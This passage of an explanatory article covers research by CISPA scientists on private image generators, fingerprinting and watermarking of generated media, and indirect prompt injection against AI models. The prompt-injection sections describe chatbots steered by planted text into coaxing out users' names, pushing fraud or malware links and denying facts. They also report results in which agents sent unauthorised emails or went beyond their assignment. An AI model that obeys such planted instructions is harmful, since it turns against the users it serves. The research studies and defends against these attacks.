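For digits, most of the loss in accuracy comes from replacing real images with generated ones. Adding privacy lowers accuracy by only another five percentage points, compared with twelve for clothing. The drop in image quality is more visible. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images, GS-WGAN scored 61 on digits, the next best private method 161, and real images about 1. GS-WGAN's advantage also depends on what the user does with the images. A random forest,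 another common type of classifier, reached 52% accuracy on GS-WGAN's digits and 66% on those from a rival method, DP-Merf.

The guarantee is weak. At $\varepsilon=10$, it allows one person's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 1.11 in the hospital example at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Chen and colleagues chose $\varepsilon=10$ because earlier papers had used it. They also built a version for data spread over many devices, where each device keeps its discriminator and sends only noisy gradients. Its $\varepsilon$ was about 600, which gives no real protection, though the method they compared it with had an $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times higher.

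The same project, on protecting genetic data with synthetic patients, helped pay for both papers. Fritz coordinates it, and in 2021 he and Chen published an article with medical researchers on the privacy of shared genomic data. Fritz co-wrote five of the six papers that Chen lists for 2024. He did not co-write the one listed for 2025, which Chen wrote with Yuan Xin, Michael Backes and Xiao Zhang and which was presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Chen's group in Tübingen is part of Moritz Hardt's department on the social foundations of computation, and Chen still lists privacy and generative models as interests.

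### Fingerprints that generators leave by themselves

Yu studied how to tell which model made a given picture. In this work, a fingerprint is a pattern in generated media that identifies the model, whether it arises naturally or is added deliberately. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2019), Yu, Davis and Fritz showed that GANs leave fingerprints even when no one adds them. They trained a classifier on 100,000 images from each of five sources, which were four types of GAN and real photographs. On new images, it identified the correct source 99.4% of the time for faces and 98.6% for bedrooms.

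The fingerprints were very specific. Yu and colleagues trained ten GANs with the same design and data but different random starting values, and the classifier still identified the source of 99.1% of the faces. It could also distinguish GANs whose training sets differed by a single picture, probably because any small difference changes the course of training and leads to different final parameters, even if the pictures look equally good. As expected, it could not distinguish two GANs with the same data and starting values. Marra and colleagues had recently found GAN fingerprints with a method from camera forensics, which reached 86.6% accuracy in the test with four types of GAN.

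Ordinary image processing could destroy these fingerprints, or at least hide them from the classifier. On faces, accuracy fell to 9.1% after the researchers added noise and to 8.8% after JPEG compression, about the same as guessing among the eleven possible sources (ten GANs and real photographs). Blurring or cropping left it just under 50%. Further training on altered images raised accuracy to 93% for noise and 88% for JPEG, but this assumes that the investigator knows how the picture was altered. On images with random combinations of changes, the retrained classifier was 73% accurate.

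The classifier also has to be trained on images from every possible source. In a later test by Yu's team, it did no better than chance at distinguishing real images from those made by generators missing from its training data.

### Fingerprints planted in the training images

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, which appeared at the ICCV vision conference in 2021, gave the job of making images traceable to the model's developer. Abdelnabi and Fritz were the other two authors. The method has four steps:

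1. Train two networks together. The encoder hides a string of 100 bits in an image with as little visible change as possible, and the decoder reads it back.
2. Choose one string for the model and hide it in every training image.
3. Train the generator on these images in the usual way.
4. Run the decoder on any suspicious image and compare the result with the known strings.

The generator learned to copy the hidden string even though nothing in the third step requires it to. In the main tests, which covered five types of generator, the decoder recovered 98% or 99% of the bits from generated images in all but one case, where it recovered 93%. Two older ways of hiding data in images did not carry over to the generator, and the decoded bits were close to random. Image quality hardly changed. The largest increase in FID was 3.75, for pictures of cats, where the unmarked generator already scored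 45.

A match of 75 of the 100 bits is enough for the developer. An unmarked image should match about 50 bits by chance, and the probability that it matches 75 or more is about 3 in 10 million. If the developer checks each image against 1,000 strings, about 3 in 10,000 unmarked images would be wrongly flagged. With this threshold, the method correctly sorted all the real and generated images in the detection tests.

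Fingerprint accuracy stayed above 75% through moderate changes to face images of 128 by 128 pixels, including JPEG compression down to a quality setting of 50 and cropping to the central 86 by 86 pixels. The fingerprint is sturdier than the natural fingerprints were before retraining, but stronger compression can still remove it. The researchers did not train a network to erase it. They argue that an attacker would need pairs of images with and without the fingerprint, and could not make them without the secret encoder.

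Yu and colleagues compare their method's perfect detection score with the scores of two detectors that look for natural traces. Yu's 2019 classifier scored about 50%, and the other detector scored between 82% and 96%. The comparison favors the new method because every generator in the test carried a planted fingerprint. The decoder would find nothing in images from a generator trained on unmarked data, which is what a person planning to deceive would use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method for responsible developers who want to publish a model and still trace its misuse.

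Each new string also requires retraining the generator, which is too expensive if every customer needs a different string. *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (2020), which Yu and Skripniuk wrote with Chen, Davis and Fritz for ICLR 2022, addresses this with a method for producing many models with different fingerprints on demand.

### A hidden mark in text

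A watermark is a hidden signal that someone deliberately places in text or images so that they can check the origin later. Text is harder to mark than images, since changing one word can spoil a sentence. In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020) trained one network to rewrite a passage of about 80 words so that it carries a four-bit message, a second to read the message back, and a third to tell rewritten text from the original. The first two learn to keep the message readable while making the rewriting hard for the third to detect. Further training rewards correct grammar and unchanged meaning.

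Most of the changes are to small words. For example, an airstrip built "at the ruins" becomes one built "on the ruins". Without the third network, the system replaced "the" with rare names such as "Milton", and other classifiers easily spotted the marked text.

The full system recovered 97% of the bits. If errors are independent, all four bits of a passage are right about 89% of the time. A single passage is weak evidence, because unmarked text matches a given four-bit message one time in 16. The method therefore combines evidence from several passages, which makes it more useful for articles than for short posts.

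The watermarking system also introduces grammatical errors, such as "who has were in office since 2009". Choosing the best of 30 rewritten versions gives better text but lowers the share of watermark bits recovered correctly to about 85%. Random deletions and synonym substitutions lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points, even when they affected a fifth of the words. An attacker who trained a similar system and watermarked the text again reduced accuracy to about 85%, and one who had the original system could reduce it to chance. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not test an attacker who has another language model paraphrase the whole text, which anyone can now do in seconds. They tested on human-written Wikipedia articles, not on a language model's output.

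### Marking AI output in 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. The EU is working out the details in a code of practice. Fritz's policy work, as listed by CISPA, includes an independent expert study on how to implement the article technically, intended to inform that code.

The best-known commercial systems work differently. Google's SynthID for text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024, slightly shifts a language model's choice of each word as it writes, while Abdelnabi's system edits finished text. In 2024, OpenAI began attaching signed information about origin to its images under an industry standard called C2PA. This information can be far more detailed than a hidden string of bits, but taking a screenshot removes it. Stable Signature, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere published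 in 2023, is closer to Yu's work. It adjusts part of a trained image generator so that every picture contains a hidden string, which avoids retraining the whole generator.

Putting the watermark inside the generator is most useful for models that people can download. If watermarking is a separate step after generation, a user can delete that code. Yu's fingerprint is in the model's parameters, and when the researchers added noise to the parameters, the pictures deteriorated badly before the share of correct fingerprint bits fell below 75%. They did not test whether further training on unmarked images could remove the fingerprint.

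## Instructions hidden in data: Sahar Abdelnabi and indirect prompt injection

Abdelnabi's watermark concerned text that a language model writes. Her best-known work concerns text that a model reads.

An application built on a language model sends the model one input that combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any material needed to answer it, such as an email or a web page. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, traced prompt injection to this step, because the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Databases have a similar weakness, which engineers avoid by sending the command and the data separately. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for the same solution, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. Chat models now receive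 labels that show where each part of the input comes from, but these labels are also text, and a model learns from training how much weight to give them.

In *Towards Aligned, Interpretable, and Steerable Safe AI Agents*, Abdelnabi illustrates the problem with a case that involves no attacker. A user asks an assistant to summarise some emails. In one of them, a colleague describes a team event and asks for a quick confirmation. The assistant sends the confirmation, although the user only wanted a summary. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants a harmful request in the data the assistant reads.

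### The 2023 paper

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who has no access to the model or the user's conversation and can only put text where an application is likely to read it. The attacker wants to turn the application against its user and can deliver the text in four ways: publishing it for a search tool to retrieve, sending it by email, tricking users into pasting it themselves, or concealing it, for example by splitting it into stages.

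The researchers grouped the possible harms into six classes and demonstrated each of them:

| Harm | Example | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxes users into revealing their real names | Test application, Bing Chat |
| Fraud | It announces a fake prize and asks users to verify their accounts | Bing Chat |
| Malware | It recommends a harmful link, or an email assistant forwards the injection to the user's contacts | Bing Chat; test application |
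| Intrusion | It fetches new orders from the attacker, or picks up the injection again from its own saved notes | Test application |
| Manipulated content | It denies that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, or leaves out a newspaper | Bing Chat |
| Loss of availability | It times out or searches for the wrong thing | Bing Chat |

In one session, a researcher posing as a journalist asked Bing Chat about the weather. The chatbot asked about the user's plans, then their job, and later used the journalist's name to make a suspicious link look personal. The planted text contained instructions to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but did not include any of these techniques.

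These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates. The researchers left measurement to later work because the outcome depends on how a conversation develops, but they noted that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. The test applications ran on OpenAI models with mock tools that returned prepared content. For Bing Chat, the researchers had the browser's sidebar read a web page stored on their own computer, so that no outsider could come across the planted text. The attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

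### Who discovered it

The idea came from outside CISPA. According to Koltermann (2023), in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers*, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of sequire technology, a security company in Saarbrücken, approached the CISPA researchers in mid-February 2023, suspecting that applications with built-in language models were vulnerable. Endres calls this "Kai's discovery" and credits CISPA with evaluating, confirming and developing it. Abdelnabi also said in a podcast interview, The CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023), that an idea from colleagues had prompted the work. In one week, the team ran the first experiments on an older GPT-3 model with simulated tools and wrote the first version of the paper. Once it had access to Bing Chat, it repeated many of the attacks and found that they worked better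 on the newer model.

Abdelnabi's list of publications credits her and Greshake as equal contributors to *Not what you've signed up for*. Greshake is the first author on the version that won a best paper award at the AISec security workshop, while Abdelnabi is first on the version for a workshop at ICML. Their co-authors are Shailesh Mishra, Endres, Thorsten Holz and Fritz. Abdelnabi had relevant experience, since she and Fritz had already studied how planted evidence can mislead automated fact-checkers.

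Prompt injection was older than its indirect form. The security company Preamble reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly that September, and Willison proposed the name the next day. In these cases, the attacker usually typed the instructions directly into the application.

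Abdelnabi writes that the 2023 work was the first to "identify, coin, and taxonomize" indirect prompt injection. The nearest precedent is a Twitter bot from September 2022 that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Strangers soon made it write absurd replies by putting instructions in their tweets. The bot collected these instructions from public data, but it was replying to the people who had written them, not working for a separate user whom they could harm.

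Willison's log of prompt injection from September 2022 to 9 February 2023 records no case of someone planting instructions in a page that a model later retrieves for another person, but one blog cannot rule out an earlier discovery. By 1 March, Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, was linking to a demonstration under the name "indirect prompt injection". The paper calls it "a grey area" whether the vulnerability was completely new, since people already knew that prompts could easily redirect language models. Abdelnabi's claim to credit is therefore strongest for the name and the taxonomy, while much of the credit for identifying the problem belongs to Greshake.

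### How institutions took it up

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) responded within months with a July 2023 warning that described the attack as an intrinsic vulnerability of language models in applications (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2023). According to Dominicus's summary of the agency's reasoning in *Indirect prompt injections in KI-basierten Apps*, people use text both to inform and to give orders, and language models inherit this ambiguity. Koltermann reports that BSI advised companies to assess the risk explicitly and to have a person authorise potentially critical actions.

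The US standards agency NIST included indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy of threats to machine learning. Willison noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an earlier edition gave the attack its own section and concluded that no foolproof defence existed. NIST published a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in March 2025. When presenting it, Vassilev listed indirect prompt injection alongside prompt injection among the main classes of attack on generative AI.

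OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language model applications. The entry covers direct and indirect injection together. Endres says that the entry and the BSI warning are based on the team's research, and that Greshake helped write the OWASP document.

The evidence is weaker for MITRE, which catalogues attack techniques, and for Microsoft. Abdelnabi lists both as having featured the work, and mentions Microsoft's "AI bug bar", its scale for rating the severity of AI flaws. Her employer, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, also says that both adopted it. Abdelnabi, one of the paper's lead authors, worked at Microsoft's security response centre from 2024, assessing AI vulnerabilities reported by outsiders.

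### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, an ICLR 2025 paper by Egor Zverev, Abdelnabi, Soroush Tabesh, Fritz and Christoph Lampert, turned the underlying weakness into a number. Let $s$ be a task, $d$ the data for it, and $x$ a "probe", a short text that looks like another task. Let $g(s,d)$ be the model's distribution of outputs when it receives $s$ as instructions and $d$ as data. The separation score is

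$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\Big[\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\ g(s+x,\,d)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how different two distributions are. A model that separates well carries out the probe only when it is among the instructions, which makes the two outputs different and the score high. If the model carries out the probe in both positions, the outputs are similar and the score is low.

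The researchers could test this without comparing whole distributions. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe. Abdelnabi gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 |
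| Gemma-7B | 56.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 | 20.8 |

In each of the three families, the larger or newer model did worse. This is likely because a more capable model detects and answers more of the requests in its input, so a small model may score well partly by failing to detect the probe. The probes were also harmless, so a model that answers a stray question about crows might still refuse to forward someone's private mail.

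### Detecting a change of task

Many defences scan incoming text for suspicious wording, but an attacker can rephrase or encode an instruction. Abdelnabi, Aideen Fay and colleagues, including Fritz, instead looked for the instruction's effect on the model in a paper for the 2025 SaTML conference, which specialises in secure machine learning. Their detector, TaskTracker, records the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, at two points. One is after the user's request, $x_{\text{pri}}$, and the other is after the request and the outside data together, $x$. For layer $l$ of the network, the difference is

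$$\Delta_l=h_l(x)-h_l(x_{\text{pri}}),$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at the last token. A simple linear classifier then decides from this difference whether the model has drifted from the user's task.

The researchers trained the classifier, TaskTracker, on harmless instructions inserted into ordinary paragraphs. According to Abdelnabi, it also recognised malicious instructions, instructions in other languages and injections in emails. Its AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.959 for Microsoft's Prompt Shield and 0.728 for Meta's Prompt Guard, both text classifiers. Retraining raised it to 0.989. TaskTracker requires access to the model's activations, so a company that only rents a model through an online service cannot use it. Even a classifier with an AUROC near 1 lets some attacks through, which matters when an attacker can keep trying. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison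 (2022) argued that if a defence works 99% of the time, someone will eventually find the exception.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

Abdelnabi co-led the organisation of LLMail-Inject, a SaTML 2025 contest that tested defences against attackers who could adapt their methods. Contestants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it take an action its user had not requested. The contest covered several defences and models, and 839 participants made 208,095 distinct submissions.

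The dataset is useful for comparing defences, but a model that resists these old attacks may still fall for new ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested 4,300 of the injections on Llama 3.3 and on SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Neither model sent an unauthorised email. But when the researchers also asked the models to warn about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. The extra training seems to have taught SecAlign to ignore suspicious text even when the user wants to hear about it.

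### Firewalls between agents

Agents that negotiate with other companies' agents routinely have to read messages from strangers. In 2025 Abdelnabi, Amr Gomaa, Eugene Bagdasarian and two colleagues proposed placing two firewalls between such agents to reduce each message to what the task requires. For a hotel booking, the user's agent might receive dates and prices but not a free-text note, and the hotel might learn the guest's arrival date but not the reason for the trip.

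Such a system does not rely on the model recognising an attack, but someone must know in advance what the task requires, which is easier for a hotel booking than for an open-ended assignment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe firewalls as only an early step.

### First results from Tübingen

Abdelnabi started her research group, COMPASS, in October 2025. One early paper, *ConVerse*, by Gomaa, Ahmed Salem and Abdelnabi, hides malicious requests in plausible conversations between agents. The agents violated privacy in up to 88% of cases and breached security in up to 60%.

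Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and question whether prompt injection is a failure to separate instructions from data. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is a statement, not an instruction, and the right response depends on whether it is true. The researchers draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be passed on. An attacker can deceive an agent about any of these.

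To test existing defences, they created 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, while the other only invited a reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 in telling them apart, close to chance. The test is demanding because neither email contains typical attack language and both invite the assistant to act.

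The results for SecAlign are more worrying. When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign still replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority and 85.1% of the neutral ones, compared with 54.0% and 49.8% for Llama. This result covers one training method in one setting, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have conflicted with the instructions, which let the assistant act on requests that fitted verifiable company policy.

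They also ran three experiments on newer models. In the first, another AI system wrote emails to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorised message. It had up to 15 attempts in each of three runs and could learn from its failures. The researchers then tried the best emails, unchanged, on other models. The second experiment tested whether agents stayed within the limits of a vaguely worded assignment, with and without a history of legitimate requests. In the third, a colleague's email combined a permitted task with a request to contact an outsider, which the user had not approved. The table shows how often each model did something it should not have.

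| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails optimised against Claude | 96.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Request outside the assignment, no history | 29.9% | 36.2% | – | 32.2% |
| The same, with history | 7.0% | 24.5% | – | 24.2% |
| Mixed email, no stated limit | 6% | 34% | 65% | – |
| Mixed email, user requires approval for outside contact | 0% | 0% | 12% | – |

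Without optimisation, the emails worked on Claude in only 0.67% of cases, so a test with fixed attacks would have made it look almost immune. The attacking system could see the assistant's developer instructions, an advantage a real attacker might lack. The last two rows involve no attacker, and in those cases a single sentence from the user prevented most of the errors.

### Can training or system design solve it?

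Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that neither can fully protect an autonomous agent. Consider two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head really has approved the refund, and in the other an attacker has invented the approval. The agent must pay with the same probability $p$ in both, since it has no information to distinguish them. Then

$$\Pr[\text{pays the attacker}]+\Pr[\text{refuses the genuine claim}]=p+(1-p)=1.$$

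Better training can change $p$, but it cannot reduce both errors at once. The argument applies only when the agent cannot check the claim. If the agent can look up the approval in a company database, it can tell the two situations apart. The proof does not show how often agents will face claims they cannot check, though Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

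Those who favour system design want guarantees that do not rely on the model's judgement. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, isolates outside content so that it cannot determine what the agent does. This suits tasks whose steps are known from the start, but an agent barred from acting on the content of emails will also ignore a genuine approval sent by email. Training the model to resist injections leaves the agent able to act on such messages, but the attacks on Claude show that a model that recognises a crude injection can still follow a more refined one.

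Indirect prompt injection now occurs outside demonstrations. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a prompt injection flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an attacker run code remotely, which was more serious than the fragile Copilot attack of 2023. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes malicious instructions on live web pages, some of them apparently meant to find out which AI systems are vulnerable. The two research teams that found these instructions saw no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

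BSI's 2023 advice still addresses the main risk for companies that deploy agents now, because a person who approves each payment can check the claim behind it, although the agent has to wait. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest combining the two approaches. Training would teach the model to judge whether a request fits its context, and a separate system would verify claims, for example by checking a sender's cryptographic signature. They have not tested this combination.
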